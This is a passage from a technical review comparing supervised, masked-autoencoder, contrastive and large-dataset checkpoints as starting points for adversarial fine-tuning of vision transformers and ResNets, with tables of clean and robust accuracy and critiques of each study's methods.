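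The supervised result is low compared with that of Singh and colleagues, who reached 39.1% from supervised weights in 50 epochs with a two-step attack. Their result is also higher than that of the MAE run. MAE therefore beat supervised weights under a recipe that worked relatively poorly for supervised weights.

Xu and colleagues trained the MIMIR version of ViT-S three times with one-step fine-tuning to check how much results vary between runs. The standard deviation was 0.14 points for clean accuracy and 0.08 for accuracy under PGD. If the other starting points vary as little, chance cannot explain MAE's lead. But they did not repeat the MAE or supervised runs, and they gave no spread for AutoAttack. The three runs averaged 71.58% clean accuracy, 0.56 points above the figure in the ablation. That gap is four times the standard deviation, so the repeated runs may have differed from the ablation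 in some setting.

The size of the test set also limits precision. MAE's lead of 1.94 points amounts to 97 of the 5,000 images that Xu and colleagues use for AutoAttack. With 5,000 images, an accuracy near 35% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The standard error of the difference is probably smaller than it would be for two independent samples, because both models were tested on the same images.

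### How MIMIR changes the masked autoencoder

MIMIR keeps MAE's reconstruction task but attacks the visible patches first, so the model has to recover the clean image from attacked patches. This pretraining uses no labels, so the attack maximises the reconstruction error instead of a classification loss.

Let x be the clean image, δ the perturbation, f_e the encoder and f_d the decoder. The encoder's features are z = f_e(x + δ), and the objective is

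$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\mathrm{MSE}}\big(f_d(f_e(x+\delta)),\, x\big) + \lambda\, I(x+\delta,\, z)\Big]$$

The last term penalizes mutual information, which measures how much information the features contain about the attacked image. Mutual information is hard to compute exactly for images, so Xu and colleagues use a kernel-based measure of statistical dependence instead, with a weight of λ = 0.00001. The pretraining attack takes one step at ε = 8/255, twice the ε used in fine-tuning on ImageNet.

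The penalty is meant to reduce the total information in the features. This should mainly remove information about the perturbation, because the features need information about the clean image to reconstruct it. One version of this argument assumes that the perturbation is independent of the image. That assumption fails for the attacks used here because they compute the perturbation from the image, so the case for the penalty depends mostly on the experiments.

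"MAE with attacked images" in the table is MIMIR without the penalty. After two-step fine-tuning, this version reached 69.96% clean and 36.90% robust accuracy, against 70.78% and 38.16% for full MIMIR. The penalty added 0.8 points of clean and 1.3 points of robust accuracy in that pair of runs. The rest of MIMIR's advantage over plain MAE presumably comes from the attacked images.

### Catastrophic overfitting

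With one-step fine-tuning, the version without the penalty had 19.32% robust accuracy, far below even the model that started from random weights. Xu and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the weak attack used in training but loses its resistance to stronger ones.

A one-step attack works well only if the direction in which the loss rises stays roughly the same along its one large step. During training, the network can learn a loss surface on which that step produces a harmless perturbation, while other perturbations of the same size still cause errors. The training loss then looks good because the one-step attack misses harmful perturbations that an attack with more steps can still find.

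The change is often sudden. In an experiment in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under the one-step attack jumped around epoch 13 on both training and test images, while test accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a similar collapse on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under seven-step PGD fell to almost zero after 19 epochs. Training on multi-step attacks avoided the collapse.

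*Blacksmith* (2023) reports that convolutional-network remedies for catastrophic overfitting work poorly on ViTs, and it proposes switching randomly between one-step and two-step attacks during training. Researchers are still investigating the cause of this overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) relates it to backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

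Adding a second attack step fixed the failed run in the ablation, raising its robust accuracy from 19.32% to 36.90%. Neither the MAE run nor the supervised run collapsed this way, but Xu and colleagues did not repeat either with two steps, so one of them may have lost some robustness to a milder form of the same problem.

The choice of attack also affected MIMIR, which had not collapsed. Two-step PGD raised its robust accuracy by 0.9 points, while two-step APGD raised it by 5.6 points, to 42.86%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points. The gain from APGD is almost three times MAE's lead over supervised weights. A stronger training attack could increase, reduce or eliminate that lead.

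### What else differed between the runs

The masked autoencoder was pretrained for 800 epochs, which took about 60 hours on four GPUs. The supervised checkpoint came from another group's recipe, so the two differed in training length, augmentation and tuning as well as objective. Epoch count alone is a poor measure of how much training each model had, because MAE's encoder processes only a quarter of each image.

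The exact length of MAE pretraining seems to matter little for clean accuracy. *AEMIM* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists ViT-B models with ordinary fine-tuning at 82.9% accuracy after 300 epochs of MAE pretraining, 83.3% after 800 and 83.6% after 1,600. Pretraining length may matter more for robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning. For MIMIR, longer pretraining improved both clean and robust accuracy.

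The fine-tuning recipe may have suited MAE better than the supervised checkpoint. Xu and colleagues list a single set of ImageNet fine-tuning defaults, in which the learning rate is multiplied by 0.65 at each layer below the classification head. The first block of a 12-block ViT therefore learns at about 0.6% of the head's rate. Xiang and colleagues use the same factor for ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B models after 800 epochs of masked pretraining, so it is a reasonable choice for MAE. If the run from random weights also used this factor, its early layers could learn very little.

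The learning rate can change results by more than the differences in the ablation. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a very small ViT on CIFAR-10 after MIMIR pretraining, raising the base learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.01 increased clean accuracy from 76.3% to 85.6%, but accuracy under PGD rose by only 1.2 points.

The baseline trained from random weights is also weak. With the light recipe of Debenedetti and colleagues, which also uses a one-step attack, a ViT-S trained from random weights was 2.3 points more robust than the MAE run, though 3.2 points less accurate on clean images. Unlike that recipe, the ImageNet defaults in *MIMIR* include MixUp, CutMix and RandAugment. MAE's 4.2-point gain over random weights would therefore probably be smaller with a well-chosen recipe.

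Longer fine-tuning runs suggest that the benefit of masked pretraining also depends on architecture. The next table compares supervised models from Singh and colleagues with MIMIR models from Xu and colleagues. All had 300 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, except the supervised ViT-B with a convolutional stem, which had 250. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Architecture | Supervised | MIMIR |
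|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 69.2 / 44.0 | 71.0 / 46.1 |
| ViT-B | 74.1 / 50.3 | 76.3 / 54.3 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 72.6 / 48.1 | 72.7 / 48.4 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 76.3 / 54.7 | 76.7 / 54.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4 / 48.6 | 72.5 / 48.8 |

MIMIR's robust accuracy was 2.1 points higher for the plain ViT-S and 4.0 points higher for the plain ViT-B. With a convolutional stem or a ConvNeXt, the two methods were within a point of each other. One possible reason is that masked pretraining and a convolutional stem both help with the same weakness in plain ViTs, so combining them adds little.

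These runs do not include plain MAE, but MIMIR beat it in all of Xu and colleagues' direct comparisons after adversarial fine-tuning. Plain MAE is therefore unlikely to gain much over supervised weights where MIMIR did not.

### Masked pretraining on CIFAR-10

Masked pretraining also gave good results on CIFAR-10 without ImageNet data. Xu and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs, then fine-tuned for 100 epochs with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. ViT-S reached 85.97% clean accuracy and 50.49% under AutoAttack starting from MAE weights, and 88.11% and 53.18% starting from MIMIR weights. The larger ViT-B reached 88.86% and 52.42% from MAE weights.

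Classic adversarial training of the same ViT-S from random weights gave 75.36% clean and 26.17% robust accuracy after 300 epochs. MAE raised these figures by 10.6 and 24.3 points. Unlike the gains that Mo and colleagues found with ImageNet weights, these needed no real images from outside the target dataset, although the experiments did use five million synthetic CIFAR-10 images in addition to the dataset's 50,000 training photographs.

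These CIFAR-10 runs included no supervised checkpoint, and Mo and colleagues' results are not a good substitute because they used patches of 4 by 4 pixels, while Xu and colleagues used 2 by 2. For a ViT-S with MIMIR pretraining, that difference alone accounted for 3.7 points of clean accuracy and 5.6 points of accuracy under PGD.

### MAE after ordinary fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned differently pretrained ViT-B models on unattacked ImageNet images for 100 epochs. Besides MAE, they tested BEiT and PeCo, which also learn by filling in hidden patches but predict a code for each patch's content instead of its pixels. The code comes from a fixed list that another network has learned.

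The table gives accuracies in percent. The attacks use ε = 0.5/255, an eighth of the size used in the ViT-S ablation.

| Pretraining | Predicts | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Class label | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 |
| BEiT | Patch code | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| PeCo | Patch code | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 |
| MAE | Pixels | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 |

MAE had higher clean accuracy than the supervised model, but its accuracy was 11.9 points lower under PGD and 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack. Xiang and colleagues measured a similar weakness in an MAE model pretrained for 1,600 epochs, which kept 11.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD at about the same ε. BEiT and PeCo were much more accurate than MAE under PGD. Like MAE, they were less accurate than the supervised model under AutoAttack, so predicting codes did not fully remove the disadvantage.

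#### Reliance on medium and high frequencies

Huang and colleagues attribute MAE's weakness to its reliance on medium and high spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, such as the broad shape of an object against its background, while high frequencies are rapid changes from pixel to pixel, including fine texture and noise. Small adversarial perturbations of natural images mostly affect the medium and high frequencies, so a model that relies on those frequencies is easier to fool.

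Two tests support the claim that MAE relies on medium and high frequencies. In one, Huang and colleagues kept only the low frequencies, and MAE's accuracy fell below that of the other models. In the other, they computed how strongly the classification loss responded to each frequency, and MAE was the most sensitive to medium and high ones. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that masked pretraining uses high frequencies and texture, while contrastive learning uses low frequencies and shape.

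It is less certain why MAE learns this way. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model has to retain fine detail to reproduce pixels, even detail that does little to identify the object. They tested part of this idea by adding a second pretraining loss, which used a small pretrained ViT to compare the features of the reconstruction with those of the original. At ε = 1/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 1.9% to 9.3%, slightly above the supervised model's 8.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 83.9%. The reconstruction target matters, but some of the improvement may come from what the small ViT had already learned.

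To test the link between frequency and fragility, Huang and colleagues learned patterns that help the model classify an image and added them to the images at test time. Patterns made of medium and high frequencies raised MAE's accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 1/255 from 0.0% to 15.9%, while patterns restricted to lower frequencies left it at 0.0%. The higher-frequency patterns also raised the supervised model's accuracy from 0.1% to 11.9%, which suggests that these frequencies are a weak point for both models.

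### Why a fragile model can start from a good checkpoint

Huang and colleagues measured a different classifier from Xu and colleagues. They tested MAE after ordinary fine-tuning, which had already taught it to classify with fragile features. Xu and colleagues' ViT-S ablation started adversarial fine-tuning directly from the pretrained encoder, without that stage.

In Xu and colleagues' own experiments, an MAE ViT-S had 77.45% clean accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning but only 0.05% under PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning, it had 35.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. MIMIR, whose pretraining included attacks, also had only 0.18% accuracy under PGD after ordinary fine-tuning. Nearly all the final robustness therefore depended on adversarial fine-tuning, although the starting weights affected how much robustness the models gained.

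The supervised model's advantage after ordinary fine-tuning also disappears under attacks smaller than those used in adversarial training. At ε = 1/255, AutoAttack already reduces the supervised ViT-B's accuracy to 0.1% and the MAE model's to 0.0%, so neither starts adversarial training more robust than the other at 4/255.

A checkpoint's weaknesses matter more when its backbone stays frozen. For ResNet-based models, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that vulnerability on ImageNet strongly predicts vulnerability on other datasets when only a linear layer is trained. Full fine-tuning can change the backbone's features, and adversarial training favors changes that make them more robust.

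A made-up example shows how the ranking of two checkpoints can reverse. Suppose each provides a coarse and a fine feature, and the classifier adds them, answering correctly when the total is positive.

- **Checkpoint A.** The coarse feature contributes 1.0, and an attack can reduce it by 0.5. The fine feature contributes 3.0, and an attack can reduce it by 6.0.
- **Checkpoint B.** The coarse feature contributes 0.6, and an attack can reduce it by 0.4. The fine feature contributes 1.0, and an attack can reduce it by 1.1.

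If the classifier uses both features, A has a higher total than B on a clean image, 4.0 against 1.6. Under attack, A's total falls to −2.5 and it gives the wrong answer, while B's falls to 0.1 and it still gives the right one. Adversarial training can teach the classifier to ignore the fine feature. A's total under attack is then 0.5 and B's is 0.2, so A becomes more robust than B.

MAE may resemble checkpoint A, but only if its coarse features are better than the supervised model's, which no one has measured after adversarial fine-tuning. The filtering test gives some reason for doubt, since MAE did worse than the supervised model when only low frequencies remained. But the classifier in that test had learned to use all frequencies, so the test does not measure how well MAE's coarse features would work if the classifier had to rely on them.

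Another possible explanation is that MAE's useful and fragile features are in different layers. Park and colleagues found that masked pretraining mainly affects the early layers of a ViT. Huang and colleagues found that attacks disturbed MAE's features more than BEiT's and PeCo's only in the last three layers. They suspect this is because fine-tuning changes those layers most. If so, adversarial fine-tuning could keep the good early layers and replace the fragile later ones.

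The learning rates in Xu and colleagues' recipe would favour this, because they let the later layers change much faster than the early ones. They could also limit how well a supervised checkpoint adapts if its early layers need more correction. In that case, some of MAE's lead in the ablation would come from the recipe rather than the pretraining objective.

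## Contrastive and other self-supervised checkpoints

There is little direct evidence on contrastive and self-distillation checkpoints as starting points for adversarial fine-tuning. In the clearest test, on CIFAR-10, starting from ordinary SimCLR weights instead of random weights raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. The test included no supervised checkpoint. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also adversarially fine-tunes DINO, one of its 40 models. Most other studies either use adversarial images during pretraining too, or measure the robustness of contrastive models without any adversarial training.

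### Selfie, rotation and jigsaw

Before contrastive learning became dominant, many self-supervised models learned from pretext tasks, whose answers come from the image itself. *Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, March 2020) tested three of them as preparation for adversarial training. In Selfie, the model sees an image with some patches masked out and picks the patch that belongs in a masked position. In the rotation task, it predicts whether the image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the jigsaw task, it sees the patches shuffled and predicts which permutation was used. None of these tasks trains the model to match two views of an image, so they are only a rough guide to contrastive checkpoints.

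Chen and colleagues tested no pretraining, standard pretraining and adversarial pretraining, each with both standard and adversarial fine-tuning. They used CIFAR-10 images in both stages. The fine-tuned network was a ResNet-50 whose first three blocks came from the pretrained model, while the rest started from random weights. Adversarial training used 10-step PGD and testing used 20-step PGD, both at ε = 8/255.

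Without pretraining, adversarial training reached 84.72% clean and 47.22% robust accuracy. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, for adversarial fine-tuning after each kind of pretraining.

| Pretext task | Standard pretraining | Adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie | 85.56 / 50.42 | 86.02 / 51.05 |
| Rotation | 86.66 / 50.95 | 85.66 / 50.40 |
| Jigsaw | 85.18 / 50.94 | 84.50 / 49.61 |

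The paper's headline gain of 3.83 points in robust accuracy and 1.3 in clean accuracy comes from adversarial pretraining with Selfie. But standard pretraining did almost as well, adding 3.2 points of robust accuracy with Selfie and 3.7 with either rotation or jigsaw. Compared with standard pretraining, adversarial pretraining added another 0.6 points for Selfie and slightly reduced robust accuracy for rotation and jigsaw.

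The standard jigsaw accuracies are identical to those the paper lists for jigsaw pretraining with random smoothing, a defence that adds noise to the images, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

Standard pretraining also seemed to shorten fine-tuning. The selected pretrained models came from epochs 45 to 60, while the model trained from random weights came from epoch 99. However, Chen and colleagues selected each model by its clean accuracy, which could exaggerate the gain in robustness. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images peaks and then declines. If the run from random weights had passed its peak by epoch 99, its robust accuracy of 47.22% would understate how robust it had been earlier.

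A later comparison fits this explanation. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, selected models by robust accuracy on held-out images instead. With this rule, adversarial Selfie pretraining improved robust accuracy by only 0.5 points over random weights, down from 3.8. They also used a smaller network and a different loss, so the selection rule may not explain the whole change.

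### SimCLR with and without attacks

Jiang and colleagues also tested ordinary SimCLR weights. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, then fine-tuned it on the same images with TRADES at β = 6. For comparison, they pretrained with three versions of SimCLR that include adversarial images. They measured robust accuracy under PGD.

| Starting weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
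|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| SimCLR | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| SimCLR, both views attacked | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| SimCLR, one view attacked | 80.82 | 52.11 |
| SimCLR, a clean pair and an attacked pair | 82.19 | 52.82 |

Ordinary SimCLR's gain of 0.61 points in robust accuracy could be chance. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and Jiang and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs. The gain of 1.67 points in clean accuracy is less likely to be chance.

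This small gain doesn't show that contrastive weights are worse than supervised ones. The SimCLR model was pretrained only on the images later used for fine-tuning, whereas Mo and colleagues' supervised checkpoints were pretrained on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 may also gain less from pretraining than a ViT. The experiment did not test a SimCLR checkpoint trained on ImageNet, which might do much better.

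Adding attacks to the pretraining made a larger difference. The best version makes two augmented views of each image, v₁ and v₂, and applies the contrastive loss once to the clean pair and once to an attacked pair:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{con}}(v_1, v_2) + \max_{\|\delta_1\|_\infty,\,\|\delta_2\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\mathrm{con}}(v_1+\delta_1,\, v_2+\delta_2)$$

The attack needs no labels because it looks for perturbations that make the features of the two views disagree. Training then pulls those features back together. The network keeps separate batch-normalisation parameters for clean and attacked images because these parameters rescale features according to their typical values, which differ between the two kinds of image. Sharing the parameters reduced robust accuracy after fine-tuning from 52.8% to 40.1%.

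This version was 2.9 points more robust than ordinary SimCLR and 0.6 points more accurate on clean images. It reached 47.4% robust accuracy on held-out images after one epoch of fine-tuning, while a model with random weights needed 74 more epochs to reach the same level. But the pretraining took 1,000 epochs with five attack steps per update, so the faster fine-tuning matters only to someone who can reuse the checkpoint many times.

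*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvCL, another adversarial version of contrastive learning. AdvCL adds two views to the usual pair, an attacked copy of the whole image and a copy that keeps only the high frequencies. It also trains the model to predict pseudo-labels, which come from clustering the features of a SimCLR model trained on ImageNet. Pretraining included attacked images for every pretrained model in the paper's comparison, so the comparison has no ordinary contrastive checkpoint.

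After adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, AdvCL reached 83.6% clean accuracy and 49.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Jiang and colleagues' best version reached 82.2% and 49.3%, and a model pretrained with supervised adversarial training reached 79.9% and 46.2%. This comparison puts the supervised model at a disadvantage, because it trained on the same images and labels in both stages and may have learned little new in the second.

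Transfer to a different dataset is a fairer test. Fan and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned the models pretrained on CIFAR-10 on STL-10, another ten-class dataset. The model with supervised adversarial pretraining reached 33.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above the 32.5% for Jiang and colleagues' adversarial contrastive model. AdvCL was highest at 34.7%, but its pseudo-labels also drew on ImageNet. The advantage of adversarial contrastive pretraining over supervised adversarial pretraining therefore depends on the target dataset and on the extra information from ImageNet in the pseudo-labels.

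### Contrastive models without adversarial training

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* compares seven self-supervised models with a supervised one, all with ResNet-50 backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1K images. The seven are SimCLR, MoCo v3, DINO, BYOL (a self-distillation method), SwAV (which groups images into clusters), and Barlow Twins and VICReg (which reduce the correlation between features). The study applies 18 attacks that compute a perturbation for each image and 16 that use one universal perturbation for all images.

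The table gives clean accuracy, followed by average accuracy over all 34 attacks. The nine transfer datasets include CIFAR-10 and collections of cars, flowers and food. "Frozen" means only a linear classifier was trained, and "fine-tuned" means ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network.

| Model | ImageNet, frozen | Nine datasets, frozen | Nine datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1 / 34.5 | 74.6 / 31.2 | 88.1 / 47.6 |
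| MoCo v3 | 74.6 / 40.5 | 80.5 / 40.3 | 88.6 / 51.7 |
| BYOL | 74.6 / 38.9 | 78.7 / 36.6 | 88.4 / 49.5 |
| VICReg | 71.3 / 37.0 | 79.9 / 37.7 | 88.8 / 47.8 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 / 36.5 | 80.3 / 37.8 | 88.8 / 48.1 |
| DINO | 75.3 / 34.2 | 80.7 / 35.6 | 88.3 / 47.7 |
| SwAV | 75.3 / 32.6 | 79.2 / 32.4 | 88.5 / 46.6 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 / 32.1 | 73.1 / 33.0 | 87.0 / 45.4 |

The study concludes that label-free models are generally more robust than the supervised one. All seven had higher accuracy under attack with frozen backbones on the nine transfer datasets, but only four did on ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning narrowed the differences, reducing MoCo v3's lead over the supervised model from 9.2 points to 4.0 and leaving DINO and VICReg almost level with it. The averages after fine-tuning may be unreliable, because two of the detailed result tables repeat per-image figures from the frozen models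 and do not match the averages below them.

These averages make all eight models look more robust than they would be at the start of adversarial training, because many of the attacks are weak. One changes only a single pixel. Under 20-step PGD at ε = 1/255, the highest ImageNet accuracy was VICReg's 1.5%. MoCo v3 had 1.1%, the supervised model 0.4% and DINO 0.2%. Adversarial fine-tuning usually uses perturbations at least four times as large, so all eight checkpoints would begin with practically no robustness.

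### MoCo v3 and DINO on ResNets and ViTs

MoCo v3 was the most robust model with a ResNet-50 backbone, but that ranking depends on the architecture. The study also tested ViT versions of MoCo v3 and DINO on ImageNet, again with a linear classifier on a frozen backbone.

| Backbone | MoCo v3, clean / attacked | DINO, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.6 / 40.5 | 75.3 / 34.2 |
| ViT of similar size | 73.2 / 28.5 | 77.0 / 41.7 |
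| ViT-B | 76.7 / 37.7 | 78.0 / 45.2 |

Changing from a ResNet to a ViT of similar size lowered MoCo v3's accuracy under attack by 12.0 points and raised DINO's by 7.5. MoCo v3 led by 6.4 points with the ResNet, but DINO led by 13.2 with the similar-sized ViT and by 7.5 with a larger ViT. DINO also led under a harder attack, 40-step PGD at ε = 1/255, where the DINO ViT-B had 8.4% accuracy and the MoCo v3 ViT-B had 1.1%.

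The comparison does not include a supervised ViT. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a supervised ViT-B kept 8.8% accuracy under PGD at the same ε, close to DINO's result, but they fine-tuned the whole network and used fewer attack steps. DINO may therefore have no advantage over supervised pretraining, even though it did better than MoCo v3.

Versions of the same method can differ more than different methods do. With ResNet-50 backbones, average accuracy under attack rose from 17.4% for the first version of MoCo to 32.4% for the second and 40.5% for the third, a range of 23 points. The eight models in the earlier table span only 8.4 points on ImageNet. The later versions of MoCo changed the augmentation and added small networks used only during pretraining, and their clean accuracy rose as well. Longer pretraining also helped MoCo v3, which scored 35.7% under attack after 100 epochs and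 40.5% after 1,000. A result for one MoCo checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about contrastive learning in general.

### Predicting robustness after fine-tuning

The available evidence suggests that the results of attacking a checkpoint mostly don't predict the results of fine-tuning it adversarially. Such a prediction would be useful because an attack takes far less compute than adversarial fine-tuning.

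For the eight ResNet-50 models, accuracy lost to per-image attacks on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.79 with accuracy lost on the transfer datasets when the backbones were frozen. After ordinary fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.12. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the drop is large. For universal perturbations, the correlation was still 0.88 after fine-tuning, so some weaknesses persist. Adversarial training mainly targets per-image attacks, and for those, the loss on ImageNet predicted little about the loss after fine-tuning.

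On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning swapped the most and least robust models. Under a one-step attack at ε = 0.25/255, the supervised model was the most robust with a frozen backbone, at 42.8%, and SwAV was the least, at 19.4%. After ordinary fine-tuning, SwAV was the most robust, at 79.9%, and the supervised model was the least, at 62.3%.

After adversarial fine-tuning, a model's robustness also depends less on how robust it was beforehand. Fan and colleagues tested five adversarially pretrained models on CIFAR-10, first with an ordinary linear classifier on the frozen backbone and then after full adversarial fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

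| Adversarial pretraining | Frozen backbone (%) | After adversarial fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCL | 42.57 | 49.77 |
| Supervised | 42.22 | 46.19 |
| Jiang and colleagues' best version | 39.13 | 49.27 |
| RoCL, another contrastive method | 28.38 | 47.88 |
| Chen and colleagues' three pretext tasks combined | 16.07 | 48.13 |

The range shrank from 26.5 points to 3.6, and the supervised model fell from second place to last. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.3. The pretext-task model started 26 points behind the supervised model and finished almost two points ahead.

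Standard checkpoints are even harder to compare by their robustness, because nearly all of them have none at the values of ε used in training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.00% robust accuracy both from random weights and after standard pretraining on each of the three tasks. After adversarial fine-tuning, however, the pretrained models had at least three points more robust accuracy than the model trained from random weights. Similarly, MAE was fragile after ordinary fine-tuning but still beat supervised weights in Xu and colleagues' ablation.

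A direct test would be to adversarially fine-tune the eight ImageNet checkpoints with the same recipe and compare the results with their earlier robustness. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) compared three convolutional architectures pretrained on ImageNet, but it used only ordinary fine-tuning and included no contrastive or self-distillation checkpoints.

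## Larger pretraining datasets: ImageNet-21K, SimMIM and CLIP on ImageNet

Most of the checkpoints compared so far were pretrained on ImageNet-1K or the target dataset, but many public checkpoints, including CLIP and ImageNet-21K models, were pretrained on far more images. When the target task is ImageNet, these extra images have added little robustness. Replacing ImageNet-1K weights with ImageNet-21K weights changed robust accuracy by less than half a point in three comparisons, and in another experiment, starting from a CLIP checkpoint gave robust accuracy seven points lower than starting from random weights. Models trained on very large datasets have reached much higher robust accuracy when they trained on attacked versions of the images from the start.

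### Supervised weights from ImageNet-21K

Singh and colleagues changed little besides the pretraining data. They replaced their supervised ImageNet-1K weights with weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Neither stage used adversarial examples. Both kinds of checkpoint therefore began adversarial training already able to classify the same 1,000 classes. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255.

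| Model and length of adversarial training | ImageNet-1K weights | ImageNet-21K weights | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, 50 epochs | 71.0 / 46.5 | 71.6 / 46.7 | +0.6 / +0.2 |
| ViT-B, 50 epochs | 73.3 / 50.0 | 73.5 / 49.6 | +0.2 / −0.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T, 300 epochs | 72.4 / 48.6 | 72.2 / 48.3 | −0.2 / −0.3 |

The largest change in robust accuracy, 0.4 points, amounts to 20 of the 5,000 test images and could easily be due to chance. The small gain for ConvNeXt-T after 50 epochs also disappeared in the longer run. A one-point difference could still have gone unnoticed, but not one as large as the gain of at least 4.5 points that the small models got from starting with ImageNet-1K weights instead of random ones.

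Mo and colleagues' results on small datasets agree with this. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet-21K weights even gave slightly lower robust accuracy than ImageNet-1K weights. This may not hold for all small tasks, since *A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports gains from ImageNet-22K weights on some of them.

### Three kinds of checkpoint in ARES-Bench

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong et al., 2023) compares supervised ImageNet-21K, SimMIM and CLIP weights as part of ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models. Like MAE, SimMIM hides patches of an image and trains the network to predict their pixels, but it works with the Swin architecture. Liu and colleagues used standard checkpoints for all three because they wanted to know whether such weights could shorten adversarial training.

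They then trained each model on ImageNet-1K with three-step PGD at ε = 4/255 and heavy augmentation. The comparison runs started from random weights and lasted 300 epochs. The experiment did not include a supervised ImageNet-1K checkpoint, so it cannot separate the effect of the extra images in ImageNet-21K from the effect of supervised pretraining in general.

| Architecture | Starting weights | Clean (%) | 100-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
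|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random | 76.6 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| Swin-B | Supervised, ImageNet-21K | 77.5 | 59.2 | 57.4 |
| Swin-B | SimMIM | 77.2 | 59.1 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B | Random | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 69.0 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

These figures come from 1,000 test images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The differences among the three Swin-B models are too small to rank them. ImageNet-21K weights were 0.1 points ahead of random weights under AutoAttack and 1.0 point behind under PGD.

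The ImageNet-21K weights mainly sped up training. Robust accuracy rose faster than from random weights, but by epoch 100 the model was about as robust as the one trained from scratch. ImageNet-1K weights might have saved just as much time. Singh and colleagues' supervised ViT-B reached 50.0% robust accuracy in 50 epochs with a two-step attack, which takes 150 forward and backward passes per training image. Liu and colleagues' ViT-B started from random weights and needed 300 epochs with a three-step attack, or 1,200 passes per image, to reach 49.7%.

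#### SimMIM

The SimMIM model's robust accuracy followed almost the same curve during training as the randomly initialized model's, and its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.4 points lower. Liu and colleagues conclude that SimMIM's features do not help adversarial training. This seems to conflict with the ViT-S ablation in *MIMIR*, where starting from MAE weights instead of random ones added 4.2 points of robust accuracy.

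Two differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy. The ViT-S trained for 100 epochs, while the Swin-B that started from random weights had 300 epochs to catch up. Swin's local windows also give it some of the structure that a plain ViT has to learn. In the longer runs of Xu and colleagues, masked pretraining helped plain ViTs more than models with convolutional layers, and a Swin may also benefit less.

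Xu and colleagues summarise the ARES-Bench results as showing that SimMIM pretraining on ImageNet-21K matches training from scratch, and that CLIP pretraining lowers performance in some configurations. The SimMIM claim merges two checkpoints, one pretrained with supervision on ImageNet-21K and the other pretrained with SimMIM on a dataset that Liu and colleagues do not name. The results therefore do not show whether masked pretraining benefits from a larger dataset. The CLIP claim is accurate, although there was only one CLIP configuration.

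#### CLIP

The CLIP model, pretrained on 400 million captioned images, scored 5.7 points lower on clean accuracy and 6.9 points lower on robust accuracy than the model trained from random weights on ImageNet-1K alone. The robust difference corresponds to 69 of the 1,000 test images, which is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of images.

Liu and colleagues attribute CLIP's poor result to separating its image encoder from its text encoder. They think the image features depend on the text they were trained to match, so adversarial training has to rebuild them, and they took the loss and accuracy curves as a sign that this happened. But if the features had only been useless, a long enough run should have ended near the result from random weights. The CLIP run finished far below that, which suggests that the CLIP weights were a bad starting point for this recipe.

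The training recipe could well be the cause. Liu and colleagues chose their augmentation, weight decay and other settings in experiments on Swin-S, and they list one learning rate, 0.0005, for Transformers. A rate that works for random weights can be too high for pretrained ones, because large early updates destroy useful features before the new classification head has learned to use them. They also did not try fine-tuning CLIP on clean ImageNet images first, which would have given it a working head.

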